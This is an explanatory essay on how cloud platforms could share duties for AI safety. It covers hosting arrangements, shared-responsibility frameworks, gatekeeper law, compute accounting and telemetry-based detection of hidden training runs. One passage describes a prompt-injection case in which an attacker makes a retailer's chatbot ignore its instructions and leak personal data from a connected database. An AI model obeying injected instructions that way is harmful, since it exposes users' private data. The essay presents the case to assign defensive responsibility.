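# Cloud platforms and responsibility for AI safety

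## Where does a cloud platform stand between an AI developer and a user?

A cloud platform is a company that hosts AI work for others by renting out chips, serving models over the internet or distributing model files. Most users of an AI product never deal with it. They deal with the deployer, the organisation that puts a model to use in an app or on a website, and they may know the name of the developer, the organisation that trained the model. The platform stands between the developer and the deployer, with its own contracts and technical controls, so researchers and lawmakers have considered giving it safety duties. How much such duties could achieve depends first on the kind of hosting.

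During training, computers perform an enormous number of calculations to adjust a model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. The weights are stored in files, and anyone with those files and suitable hardware can run the model. Running a model to produce an answer to a prompt is called inference. Some developers keep their weights private, while others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

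A large training run uses thousands of specialised chips at once. They are usually close together on a fast network because they must constantly exchange results. Inference takes far less computing per request, but there are many requests. In spring 2026 Google reported that its models were processing more than 16 billion tokens (fragments of words) a minute for customers who called them directly, up from 10 billion the previous quarter, according to Campus Technology's *Google Intros New Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* (2026).

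*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes data centres that house tens of thousands of AI chips. Few organisations can pay for such a building in advance, and large operators run them more cheaply, so developers often rent computing power instead. *Cloud Reassurance* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2024) reported that three American hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google) held about two-thirds of the world market for rented computing infrastructure and platforms in 2023. That figure covers all kinds of cloud computing and predates much of the growth of the neoclouds, newer and smaller companies that mainly rent out AI chips.

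### Three hosting arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, the platform is a compute provider, which rents out chips for customers to run their own software on. The customer puts the model's weights on the rented machines and handles the prompts and answers itself. Some large customers bring in the provider's engineers to help build their systems, as Pendleton and colleagues point out. The provider then knows the set-up in depth, but it knows little about a self-service customer beyond billing data and patterns of network traffic. The provider sets rules through an acceptable-use policy, the part of the contract that lists what a customer may not do. It can also end the rental, but that stops everything on the machine, not just the offending conversation.

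In a managed model service, by contrast, the platform runs a ready-made model and sells access to it, usually by the token. Examples include Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Foundry and Vertex AI, which Google renamed Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform in 2026. Prompts and answers pass through the platform's own software. For models it hosts itself, including OpenAI's, Microsoft filters prompts and answers in real time and runs automated monitoring for signs of misuse. Its employees may read flagged messages, and it can slow or suspend a customer's access. OpenAI does not receive the messages. Heim and colleagues exclude ready-made services from their definition of a compute provider, so proposals for compute providers do not automatically fit managed model services.

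The developer of a closed model can still set conditions. Some developers let AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sell their models only if someone can review what customers write. Under the terms in AWS's *Data retention*, AWS staff do the review, and the developer receives none of the customers' text. In October 2026 the requirement applied to two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. AWS kept prompts and answers from both models for up to 30 days, and customers normally could not use either model without agreeing to human review. AWS did not retain prompts or answers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

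Microsoft and Anthropic have divided the work the other way round. Microsoft bills customers who buy Claude through Foundry, but it states that Anthropic operates the inference and is the data processor. Tech Wire Asia (2026) reported that this holds whether the model runs on Microsoft's machines or Anthropic's. According to InfoQ (2026), automatic safeguards can also flag a message for Anthropic's Trust and Safety staff, in which case it leaves Microsoft's cloud. Who reads a suspicious prompt to Claude therefore depends on the platform through which the customer bought access.

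The third arrangement is the model hub, a public library of model files. Hugging Face has been the main global platform for sharing open-weight models since 2019 (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, *Economies of Open Intelligence*, 2025). Hugging Face (2026) counted 13 million users and more than 2 million public models, though the 200 most popular models made up almost half of all downloads. A hub stores weights and distributes copies, but does not receive what people later type into those copies.

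Hugging Face can control what is available on its platform, but it can't recall a file that somebody has already copied. Its *Terms of Service* (2022) allows the company to remove content at its sole discretion and close accounts with or without cause. For a model that its community flags as high-risk, Hugging Face also lists milder steps, such as making the model less visible or asking the author to make it private. Authors can also require users to give personal details and accept terms before a download, as Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* explains.

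| | Compute provider | Managed model service | Model hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the weights? | The customer, on rented machines | Usually the platform | The hub, and everyone who has downloaded a copy |
| Who sees prompts and answers? | The customer | The customer and whoever operates the model: usually the platform, sometimes the developer | Whoever runs the copy |
| Who sets the rules? | The provider, by acceptable-use policy; the developer, by licence | The platform and the developer | The hub, by its terms; the model's author, by licence and access gate |
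| Who can switch it off? | The provider, by ending the rental | The platform, for one customer or one model; the developer where it operates the model | The hub can stop new downloads; nobody can recall old ones |

The columns are types of service, and a single company can appear in several. Hugging Face, for example, also sells hosted inference, and for those customers it acts as a managed model service.

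### One chatbot, three routes

A furniture retailer that wants a chatbot to answer questions about deliveries and returns might pick an open-weight model, such as one from Alibaba's Qwen family. An older version of the Foundry catalogue offers three routes to such models, though not every model is available through all three. Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog* describes how the work is divided on each route.

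The retailer can rent virtual machines reserved for its own use, which it manages itself and on which Foundry places the model's weights. Microsoft scans the software packages of the models it sells directly for flaws that could leak data, but it does not scan every model in the catalogue, and it advises customers to add their own network protections. Microsoft can measure how heavily the chips are used, but nobody there can tell if the retailer's chatbot promises a refund that the retailer does not offer.

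The retailer can instead call a copy of the model that Microsoft runs. Shoppers' questions then pass through Microsoft's service, which screens both questions and answers for certain categories of harmful content if content filtering is on. Microsoft does not share the messages with the model's publisher, but it may share the retailer's contact details and volume of use. The false refund would probably still get through, because a filter for violent or hateful text does not check answers against a furniture shop's returns policy.

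The last route is to download the model's files, from this catalogue or from a hub, and run them anywhere. Microsoft makes the customer responsible for all data handling from that point on. If the retailer runs the chatbot on its own server, no cloud platform can monitor or control it. Renting chips from a neocloud brings a provider back in, but that provider may not know which model the retailer is running.

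Alibaba has little role in any of these routes. It trained the model and wrote the licence, but after publication it has no technical means of monitoring or stopping the chatbot. When an open-weight model runs on a cloud platform, the platform is often the only company besides the deployer that could intervene.

### Shared responsibility, and what it leaves out

Cloud companies already have a standard way of dividing duties with their customers. Under AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, AWS handles security "of" the cloud, which covers the buildings, the hardware and the software layer that keeps customers apart. Customers handle security "in" the cloud, which covers what they put on top. The customer's duties depend on the service. A customer who rents a bare virtual machine must patch its operating system and configure its firewall. With a storage service, AWS takes care of the operating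 system, and the customer manages its data, encryption options and access permissions. Some tasks, such as patching and staff training, fall to both AWS and the customer, each for its own systems and people.

The scheme assumes that customers can do their share, but Pendleton and colleagues observe that many, especially smaller firms, have cut their IT staff since moving to the cloud and may no longer have the expertise to understand their risks.

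Two industry bodies have extended the idea to AI. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation that publishes security standards, released its AI Controls Matrix in 2025 and version 1.1 in June 2026. Version 1.1 has 247 control objectives in 18 domains, with guidance for five roles: model provider, application provider, orchestrated service provider, AI customer and cloud service provider (Bregkou 2026, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*). Its Model Security domain covers risks that ordinary cloud standards do not, such as weight theft and model poisoning.

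For cloud companies the matrix goes some way beyond buildings and patches. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* (2026), an auditor should check how the company vets the models that it publishes to customers, and whether it filters hostile prompts and unsafe outputs. But the yardstick for the filters is the organisation's own policies and the applicable law, and the Alliance defines the cloud company's role as managing security, privacy and compliance risks in its own services. The overlap with regulation is also limited. By Bregkou's count the EU AI Act fully covers 50 of the 247 controls and has no counterpart to 85, mainly because the Act does not prescribe infrastructure security. (The count runs in one direction: how much of the Act the matrix covers is a separate matter.)

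The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, wants exactly one party to be accountable for each component of an AI system. Its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) works through a case that could happen to the furniture retailer. An attacker types a message that tricks the chatbot into ignoring its instructions, a technique called prompt injection, and the chatbot gives out personal data from a connected database. The developer is responsible for the model's vulnerability to prompt injection and for documenting it. The cloud platform is responsible for the separation between customers that keeps the damage from spreading. The builder of the application should have checked inputs and restricted access to the data, and the deployer should have decided which data the chatbot could reach. A retailer that built its own chatbot would have both the builder's and the deployer's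 responsibilities.

CoSAI's scheme fits open-weight models badly. It makes the model's developer accountable for content filtering and for the model's safety systems, with the cloud platform in a supporting role. But Alibaba, for example, cannot filter conversations when its open-weight models run on machines it has no access to. The largest platforms also haven't all adopted an AI version of shared responsibility, and CoSAI noted in May 2026 that AWS had not published one.

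A larger omission is that shared responsibility doesn't cover harm that customers do to outsiders, because it exists to protect the customer's own system. Suppose that fraudsters, rather than a retailer, rent the chips and use the same model to write convincing messages to pensioners. If the provider guards its buildings and patches its systems, and the fraudsters set up their firewall carefully, both have met their responsibilities under the scheme, even if the pensioners lose their savings. Pendleton and colleagues raise a related worry that third parties have little view of the cloud and can still suffer when it fails, but they discuss outages rather than misuse.

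The omission may matter little when the deployer is a known and solvent business. CoSAI cites a customer who sued a Canadian airline because its chatbot had misstated the bereavement policy. The airline, as deployer, had to pay $812.02, and nobody needed to pursue its suppliers. When the deployer is a fraud gang, the victim has no such defendant. The platform may be the only identifiable company involved, and its contracts tend to place responsibility elsewhere. Hugging Face, for example, makes users "solely and exclusively responsible" for their use of its services, while it keeps the right to remove anything that concerns it. Such terms allow a platform to act against a harmful customer but do not oblige it to do so for the benefit of third parties.

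### Several roles in one company

Cloud platforms often have a stake in the models they sell, so they are not always neutral parties between developer and user. Google rents out chips and develops the Gemini models, which it sells alongside open models and other companies' models in its catalogue, Google Cloud's *Model Garden on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*. The catalogue has included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 since 1 September 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Anthropic competes with Google, which has also invested in it. Amazon and Microsoft likewise rent out computing hardware, sell other companies' models, develop their own and invest in AI developers.

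The business magazine Raconteur points out that the cloud differs from utilities such as water and electricity, to which people sometimes compare it, because the companies that own the infrastructure also sell the products that largely determine how customers use it. A platform that has to police a customer may therefore be policing a rival, or a company in which it holds shares.

At the far end of the scale, the developer and the host are the same company. Meta trains models in data centres that it runs for itself, so no outside host has a contract to enforce. Heim and colleagues would count such in-house suppliers as compute providers too, so that a developer could not escape the rules by classing its computing as internal use.

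## Why give the company in the middle duties of its own?

Legislators usually aim penalties at the person who does the harm. When that person is hard to find or deter, they sometimes place a duty on somebody whose help the wrongdoer needs. Pharmacists must see a prescription before they hand over certain drugs, and banks must check who is opening an account. In *Gatekeepers* (1986), the American legal scholar Reinier Kraakman used the word "gatekeepers" for private parties who can prevent misconduct by refusing to cooperate with it.

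### When a gatekeeper works

Kraakman set four conditions for making gatekeepers liable. Ordinary penalties must fail to deter serious misconduct. The gatekeeper must have too little reason of its own to prevent such misconduct. It must be able and willing to stop the misconduct reliably, even if wrongdoers offer it money or could take their business elsewhere. Legal rules must be able to make it detect misconduct at a reasonable cost. If wrongdoers can bribe or bypass the gatekeeper, the duty mainly burdens honest customers.

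He compared some gatekeepers to bouncers, who keep people out, and others to chaperones, who watch them once they are inside. A cloud platform acts as a bouncer when it runs a know-your-customer (KYC) check, verifying who a customer is and who owns it before serving it. It acts as a chaperone when it monitors for abuse by reviewing the requests and answers that pass through a managed model service. A compute provider is better suited to screening customers than to monitoring them, since it normally doesn't see the prompts.

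Cloud customers fit Kraakman's conditions unevenly. Ordinary penalties do little against the fraud gang that writes to pensioners, because police may never find it. A company that trains frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, is easier to penalise because it has an address, assets and a reputation, although those assets might not cover the damage from a catastrophe. But the gang can bypass the platforms more easily, since it needs little computing and can run an open-weight model on its own machine. The company needs thousands of linked chips, which few platforms can supply. Platform duties are therefore most dependable against customers whom other laws can also reach.

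*Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (2017), by Kenneth Abbott, David Levi-Faur and Duncan Snidal, offers a broader model. A regulator that lacks staff, technical knowledge or day-to-day access works through an intermediary, such as an auditor or a certification body, to influence the companies it wants to regulate. The intermediary has its own interests, so somebody must also monitor it.

### What US law already requires of a host

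Kraakman's second condition is that platforms have too little reason to act. Whether this is true depends partly on how far they are already legally responsible for what their customers do. In the United States they mostly are not, though AI has made this less certain.

Section 230 of the Communications Act, which Congress added in 1996, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. A separate clause protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. Section 230 does not protect services from federal criminal prosecution or intellectual property claims. A model hub that distributes another organisation's weights probably has a good argument that Section 230 protects it.

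It is less clear whether Section 230 covers a model's output. The statute protects a service only for other people's information, and it treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information as a source of it. When a managed model service produces a defamatory answer, the user wrote the prompt, the developer trained the model and the platform ran the model that produced the words. In the oral argument of *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated text might fall outside the protection, but the Supreme Court decided the case without ruling on Section 230.

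Even without Section 230, a victim would need a legal ground for suing. Under negligence law, a business generally has no duty to control what other people do, with exceptions for special relationships and for handing something dangerous to a person who is likely to misuse it. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a claim that Twitter, Google and Facebook had aided a terrorist attack because Islamic State used their services. The claim rested on an anti-terrorism statute, but the Court drew on general principles. It compared the companies to email and mobile phone providers and saw no general duty to drop customers who turn out to be criminals. Monitoring customers can increase a platform's legal exposure, because in many states someone who takes on a protective task must perform it with reasonable care.

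The result may differ when a cloud company does more than ordinary hosting. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued a chatbot company over her son's suicide. She also sued Google, alleging that it had supplied the company with technology and cloud computing. A federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of the claims, including claims against Google. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case produced no final ruling on what such a supplier owes users.

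Contract law helps the platform more than the victim. An acceptable-use policy lets the platform suspend a customer, but outsiders, including victims, normally cannot enforce the policy because they are not parties to it. Many cloud contracts also make the customer cover the platform's losses if a third party sues, though that promise is worth very little when the customer is a fraud gang.

Platforms still have commercial reasons to avoid notorious customers, but those reasons may not lead them to look very hard for them. *Closing the Remote Access Loop* (2026), an article in *Issues in Science and Technology* by a visiting fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives an example. Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used AWS to remotely access advanced Nvidia chips that US export controls barred Chinese buyers from purchasing.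 This became known only because Reuters journalists searched through Chinese procurement documents.

### Four jobs for a compute provider

The most detailed proposal for platform duties, which Heim and colleagues published in March 2024, treats compute providers as regulatory intermediaries. It would supplement the rules for AI developers and concern only customers who use computing on the scale of frontier models. The proposal responds to a weakness in those rules, which is that regulators largely rely on what developers report about themselves. A compute provider has separate evidence because it must measure usage to bill its customers. One provider often serves several developers, and there are far fewer providers capable of frontier work than there are banks.

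The proposal would make the provider a securer, a record keeper, a verifier and, in some cases, an enforcer. As a securer, it would guard its buildings and networks so that thieves could not copy the weights of an unreleased model. Providers already do much of this to keep their customers. Heim and colleagues argue for legal standards because a stolen model could also hurt people outside the contract, whom the industry's shared-responsibility schemes leave out.

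A cloud provider with a record-keeping duty would record who used how much computing, and when. If an AI system malfunctioned and caused financial losses, investigators could use the records to trace who had built and deployed it. The provider could keep the detailed records confidential until a court or an investigation required them, and give the government only aggregate figures in the meantime.

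A cloud provider acting as a verifier actively checks its customers' claims. Suppose a law requires developers to notify the government before training a model with more than a threshold amount of computing. A developer tells its provider that it used the provider's chips to train several small models, each below the threshold. The provider compares this account with the actual pattern of use and reports any discrepancy to the regulator. The developer could still split one large job among several providers, so Heim and colleagues want all of them to report computing use in a standard form that lets a regulator add up the amounts.

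As an enforcer, the provider could withhold chips until the developer proved that it had notified the government, or slow a job down during an investigation. Heim and colleagues keep enforcement separate from verification. Police intelligence may justify cutting off a customer who has passed every check, and a failed check may call for something milder than disconnection. In their most dramatic example, the provider disables an AI system that spreads like a computer worm, although they concede that providers could not yet identify a specific model without looking at the customer's code or data.

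Other industries already work this way. Airlines, for example, keep passenger records, verify identities and refuse to board people in specified circumstances. The arrangement also has a practical advantage over export controls on chips, because a provider can end a rental but a seller cannot recall a chip that has left the country. This benefit shrinks if customers can rent from a country with looser rules, and Heim and colleagues accept that their scheme depends on several governments adopting it.

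### Should the cloud be neutral?

Opponents of platform duties often compare infrastructure to a utility. An electricity company does not ask what its customers think or make before supplying them, and customers could hardly plan their lives or businesses if it did. In *Cloudflare's abuse policies & approach* (2022), Matthew Prince and Alissa Starzak of Cloudflare, which protects websites from attack, argued similarly that a phone company does not end somebody's service for saying hateful things. Days later, Cloudflare nevertheless blocked a harassment forum, citing an immediate threat to human life.

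*How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) traces the argument's legal history back at least to the Roman Empire. In the United States, the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 required railways to charge reasonable and just prices and prohibited discriminatory practices. Congress applied similar principles to telecommunications in 1934. Neutrality rules can require a company to serve everyone who comes, to treat customers equally, or both. Ramzanali, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, wants such rules for the cloud because many businesses now depend on a few suppliers.

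A platform could refuse to serve fraudsters and remain neutral among everybody else. The American net-neutrality rules, for example, protected only lawful content from interference by broadband companies. Neutrality is harder to reconcile with safety when an activity is legal but may be dangerous. Training a very large model is legal, so a strictly neutral provider would have no grounds for treating it differently from a weather simulation of the same size.

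Ramzanali combines neutrality with customer checks. He would forbid cloud companies to discriminate in access, price or quality among similar customers seeking "lawful and reasonable use", and require them to publish their policies on refusing service. He would also have Congress direct the Commerce Department to finalise a rule, first proposed in 2024, that requires providers of computing infrastructure to verify their foreign customers. He would remove the part about reporting the training of large AI models, which civil-society groups had criticised as impractical and unsupported by proven risks. Heim and colleagues, by contrast, would extend record keeping on frontier-scale users to American customers.

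His two policies fit together because an identity check does not require the platform to judge what a customer is doing. But the wording of the sample bill in his appendix leaves more room for conflict than his summary suggests. It bans discrimination among "similarly situated users" but leaves out the words about lawful and reasonable use, so a cloud company that dropped a customer over a safety concern would have to argue that the customer was not similar to the others. The bill also restricts how cloud companies can use private information about customers' cloud use for business decisions other than providing or improving cloud services. Congress would probably need to add an explicit exception for safety checks.

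### Who knows the risk, and who decides?

Another objection is that safety duties are needed but should fall on developers and deployers. The developer has tested the model and knows what it can do, while the deployer knows who will use it and for what. The compute provider sees a bill and some technical measurements, which may look much the same for a hospital and a weapons programme. CoSAI's framework follows a similar logic in making the developer accountable for content filtering.

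Even a model's developer can lack context about how the model is used. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a model asked for a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from fraud, because the difference depends on what the sender does with the message. If the model and its developer lack that context, a company that only rents out the chips is even less likely to have it.

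This argument is strong against making compute providers judge dangers, but weaker against the narrower duties that Heim and colleagues propose. A provider can report that a customer used ten times the computing it had declared without knowing whether the customer's model is dangerous. The objection also assumes that the developer and deployer cooperate. The developer of an open-weight model may have no technical control over it after publication, and a criminal deployer will not carry out its duties.

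A third group of critics worries more about the platform's power than about its knowledge. After Cloudflare dropped a neo-Nazi website in 2017, its chief executive, Matthew Prince, told his staff that no one should have the power he had just used. Access to computing now affects who can do research, start a company or publish a model, yet a private company doesn't have to offer its customers a hearing or an independent appeal. Penalties for serving the wrong customer could also lead platforms to turn away legitimate ones. The US Treasury found in its *De-risking Strategy* (2023) that banks had dropped or restricted groups such as small money-transfer businesses and charities working abroad, largely because checking them cost too much for the profit they brought in. A cloud company facing similar penalties might refuse a foreign university for the same reason.

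The fellow who told the Shenzhen story also responds to a related fear that customer checks would amount to government surveillance. The fellow says providers would verify customers' identities and pass that information to federal authorities, but the government would not see the private content of anyone's account. The fellow compares this to banking, which is less reassuring than it sounds because banks must also report suspicious transactions, and those reports can describe what individual customers did with their money.

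Cloud companies' contracts already let them disconnect customers, often on broad grounds, so rejecting platform duties would not take this power away. A law could limit their discretion by requiring reasons, notice and an appeal, or increase it by punishing them for serving a dangerous customer but not for cutting off a harmless one. The objection to platform duties is strongest against the second kind of law.

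### Policing partners and rivals

The hyperscalers have large investments in developers they would have to police. By September 2025, according to Ramzanali, Microsoft had invested nearly $14 billion in OpenAI, Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic, and Google's parent company Alphabet had put at least $2 billion into Anthropic.

The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, examined the three partnerships in a January 2025 staff report. As Ramzanali summarises it, the deals combined equity with revenue sharing, exclusivity rights, commitments to spend on the partner's cloud, exchanges of information and some forms of control. The staff found that hyperscalers gave business partners better prices, and that one had moved a start-up down the queue for scarce chips to serve its partner, a large AI developer.

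A platform with safety duties might therefore be tempted to overlook a violation by a developer in which it holds shares. It might also examine a rival more strictly or take longer to approve the rival's training run, and it might use what it learned during safety checks to improve its own products. Companies have long complained that AWS copies products that customers built on its services, and a duty to inspect workloads would give a platform more to copy. In Kraakman's terms, the developer's cloud contract gives such a gatekeeper a financial reason to be lenient even without a bribe. The FTC's findings concern commercial favouritism, however, and do not show that a hyperscaler has relaxed a safety check for a partner.

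Market concentration makes gatekeeping easier and its abuse more serious. AWS holds about 28% of the global cloud market, Microsoft's Azure 21% and Google Cloud 14%, according to Kirkwood (2026), in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*. Their combined share is about 63%, while Ramzanali puts the three largest American commercial banks at 35% of their market by assets. A regulator can therefore reach much of the cloud market through a few companies, but a customer refused by all three has fewer alternatives than a person refused by the three largest banks.

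Heim and colleagues acknowledge the competition concerns but expect their proposal to have only a limited effect, because it covers only large providers and customers whose workloads cost tens of millions of dollars or more. This narrow scope addresses the concern about burdening small companies but not the one about favouritism, since the few customers covered include the developers in which the hyperscalers have invested.

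Microsoft itself is now asking for some of these duities. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for wider, risk-based customer checks and mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wants the government to require cloud companies to screen customers who develop AI and to report questionable behaviour, according to The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026). In *Microsoft doesn't follow the AI safety rules it just pitched to Congress*, Endicott (2026) says this sudden push for rules looks like an attempt to keep smaller rivals from competing. The timing is weak evidence for that reading, because Microsoft had already proposed customer checks in 2023. Cost is a better argument, because Microsoft can spread the expense of a compliance department over far more customers than a neocloud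 can.

Ramzanali proposes splitting the companies up. Within a year of his bill becoming law, a business that rented out computing infrastructure could no longer own one that develops or sells AI models. This would remove much of the conflict, but it would apparently also weaken oversight. On a plain reading, the infrastructure company would have to give up its managed model service too. A separate company could run that service and its filters, but no single firm would see both the chips and the conversations. The bill also exempts companies that use only their own computing, such as Meta.

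### Putting a regulator above the platform

European regulators have chosen to supervise the largest platforms rather than break them up. On 8 December 2026 the European Commission designated AWS and Azure as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that places extra obligations on the most powerful digital companies. AWS and Azure are the first cloud services to receive this status. A gatekeeper is a company that other businesses depend on to reach customers, so the designation concerns market power and creates no duty to prevent AI misuse.

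A company normally comes under the DMA if, among other criteria, its service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. Cloud companies sell mostly through business contracts, which makes individual users hard to count, and neither Amazon's nor Microsoft's cloud service met these thresholds. The European Commission therefore opened separate investigations in November 2025. According to the Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*, the two companies are the largest cloud providers in the EU and have held leading positions for nearly two decades. Their proprietary technical features make it hard for businesses to leave, and their heavy investment in AI services reinforces this dependence.

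Amazon and Microsoft have six months to comply and risk fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover if they fail. Faisal (2026) reports in *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers* that Amazon plans to challenge the decision in court, while Microsoft objects that the Commission left out Google Cloud. The practical effect is still uncertain. Kirkwood identifies two obligations that suit cloud services well: companies must not hinder switching between software services, and they must let users transfer their data continuously. Few of the other provisions were written for the cloud, and a third investigation, into whether the DMA can deal with unfair practices in this market, remains open.

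A customer who can switch quickly from AWS to another provider is less exposed to unfair treatment, but can also leave a strict provider for a lax one. If safety checks are voluntary, a provider that does them well may lose customers to its competitors. A common legal minimum would reduce that problem, since customers who switched would face the same checks again.

A common minimum could also limit conflicts of interest. The regulator would write the rules, and the platforms would apply them under its supervision. Heim and colleagues suggest that governments could charter or register compute providers, much as American banks need a charter before they can accept federally insured deposits. Another option they suggest is to attach conditions to the licences for buying specialised chips. The regulator could then inspect a provider's records and compare how often Amazon reported Anthropic with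 how often it reported Anthropic's competitors.

Supervision of this kind works best when the rule leaves little to judgement. An inspector can easily check whether a provider verified a customer's owners or reported a training run above a threshold. It is harder to check whether a provider was right to find a customer's behaviour "questionable", or whether an engineer really needed three weeks to approve a rival's workload. The platform's own interests have more influence on the outcome when a duty involves more discretion.

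The United States still lacks much of the regulator's side of this arrangement. Heim and colleagues built their main example on Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report very large training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Congress has not enacted a replacement requirement that compute providers could help verify. In spring 2026, according to the fellow's article in *Issues*, American cloud providers still had no binding obligation to verify their customers. So when they cut off a customer over a safety concern, they usually act under their own contracts, without a public rule that the customer could hold them to.

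## What can a cloud provider see and stop?

A compute provider's contract usually lets it disconnect a customer, but the provider first needs some evidence of what that customer is doing. Providers do not normally read customers' code, data or prompts, but they keep records for billing and for detecting overheated servers and failed network links. Proposals to give providers safety duties depend largely on how much providers can learn from these records.

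### Five layers of data

Heim and colleagues sorted the information into five layers, drawing on providers' privacy policies and on interviews with six commercial providers, large and small.

| Layer | Examples | Does the provider normally collect it? | How easily could a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, payment card, internet address | Yes | Easily, for much of it |
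| Billing records | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | With great difficulty, if at all |
| Cluster measurements | Power draw, traffic between servers | Yes | Only by changing how the job runs, probably at a cost in speed |
| Chip measurements | How busy the chip's cores and memory are | Some providers do | Only by changing how the job runs, probably at a cost in speed |
| Code and data | Programs, training data, model settings | No | It depends on the method of checking |

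Customers supply their own names and addresses, so a fraud gang can open an account with a stolen card and an invented company. But the provider creates the billing record, so the gang cannot hide how many chips it uses. Power, traffic and chip measurements come from the job itself, so a customer can change them only by making the chips work differently. That usually wastes some of the computing the customer has paid for, which is expensive on a training run that costs tens of millions of dollars.

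How much a provider can see also depends on the type of rental. With virtual machines, the provider runs its own software underneath the customer's. With "bare metal" rentals, the customer controls all the software on the server, and the provider has trouble reading the chip's internal counters, though it still runs the network and knows how many servers the customer has. Large AI jobs usually get servers of their own, so a provider may have the least detailed view of the customers that matter most to a regulator.

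### Counting calculations

Some laws impose duties only above a set amount of computing, called a compute threshold. Compute accounting means estimating how many calculations a customer's job has used. The simplest method needs only the billing record and two assumptions about the chips.

Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations a second, an operation being a single addition or multiplication. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so the provider assumes that they reach 40% of that maximum. Ninety days contain 7,776,000 seconds, which gives:

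10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ operations

The result is above the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵, beyond which the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, but below the 10²⁶ threshold in the revoked 2023 US executive order.

The 40% is a guess, but the provider can draw some conclusions without it. Even at full speed for the whole period, these chips could perform only about 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations, so the provider can tell from the billing record alone that the customer did not cross the American line on this cluster. The customer could have crossed the European line at any utilisation above about 13%.

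Estimates of a job's total computation also depend on the maximum speed assumed for each chip. Heim and colleagues estimated that a run of 10²⁶ operations would take around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days at 34% utilisation. At a maximum of 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, about 38,000 would be enough, so their estimate implies a lower maximum speed. The same chip can have several maximum speeds because it calculates faster in less precise number formats. A legal threshold that doesn't specify the format would let two honest providers report different totals for the same job.

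Providers can refine the estimate by reading counters inside the chip that record how many instructions it has executed, and by measuring the flow of data to and from its memory. Power draw helps when neither measurement is available, but it does not rise in proportion to the work done. Recording the rate of computing as well as the total is also useful, because a customer might start a run with one provider and continue it with another.

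All these methods share a more basic limit, which is that the bill covers everything a customer ran, while the threshold applies to a single model. The customer with 10,000 chips might have trained one model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, or five models with 6 × 10²⁴ each, all below the European threshold. It might also have trained nothing and used the chips to answer questions from the public. The total is the maximum for any single job, and the provider needs other evidence to learn how the customer divided it.

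### Recognising a training run

Workload classification means inferring from technical measurements what kind of job a customer is running. This is possible because training and inference make different demands on the hardware. During inference, data passes forward through the model once for each piece of output. During training, the computer also works backwards through the model to calculate how each weight should change, then updates the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as many calculations as the forward pass, so training on a token takes roughly three times as much energy as processing it in inference.

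In a large training run, the chips exchange results about once a second, and power use dips during each exchange. Over longer periods, power use looks steady. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) compares training to a large industrial plant, with chips running near full power for days or months, while the load from inference varies randomly. A large training run also exchanges little data with the outside internet, unlike a public chatbot, which constantly sends and receives data.

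Early research gave encouraging results under easy conditions. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) released data from 3,430 labelled jobs on a university computing cluster, including time series of chip use, memory use and temperature. The jobs covered ten neural-network architectures for images, language and graphs. Classifiers trained on the data could tell the architectures apart with about 95% accuracy. But the team that released the data had run the jobs itself, on few types of hardware and probably with more uniform software than real customers use. Sorting ten known architectures also doesn't show that a provider could spot an unreported frontier model.

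Later work comes closer to what a provider needs. Rahman and Tajdari (*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, 2026) tested whether a cloud company could recognise training that a customer was trying to hide. Every second, they recorded nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as power, temperature and memory in use. They used nothing from the customer's code or data. Their 1,404 runs covered nine chip models and included ordinary training, inference, scientific computing, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, catching 98.9% of training and wrongly flagging 3.06% of other work.

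Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds devising ways to disguise training and retraining the classifier to detect them. It averaged 95.2% accuracy on unfamiliar types of disguise. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% when the person designing the disguise had studied an earlier version of the classifier. Disguised training spread over several chips was easier to detect, at 99.6% or better, because the traffic between chips revealed it. That is encouraging for detecting large runs, but the biggest machines in the experiment had eight chips, and a frontier run uses thousands.

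Monitoring whether the weights in a chip's memory change would distinguish training from inference more conclusively than any of these signals, because training changes the weights repeatedly and inference does not. Providers could not monitor this when Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that a working method was up to three years away. It also cautions against relying on number formats to tell the two apart, because some developers now train large models with the low-precision numbers that people associate with inference.

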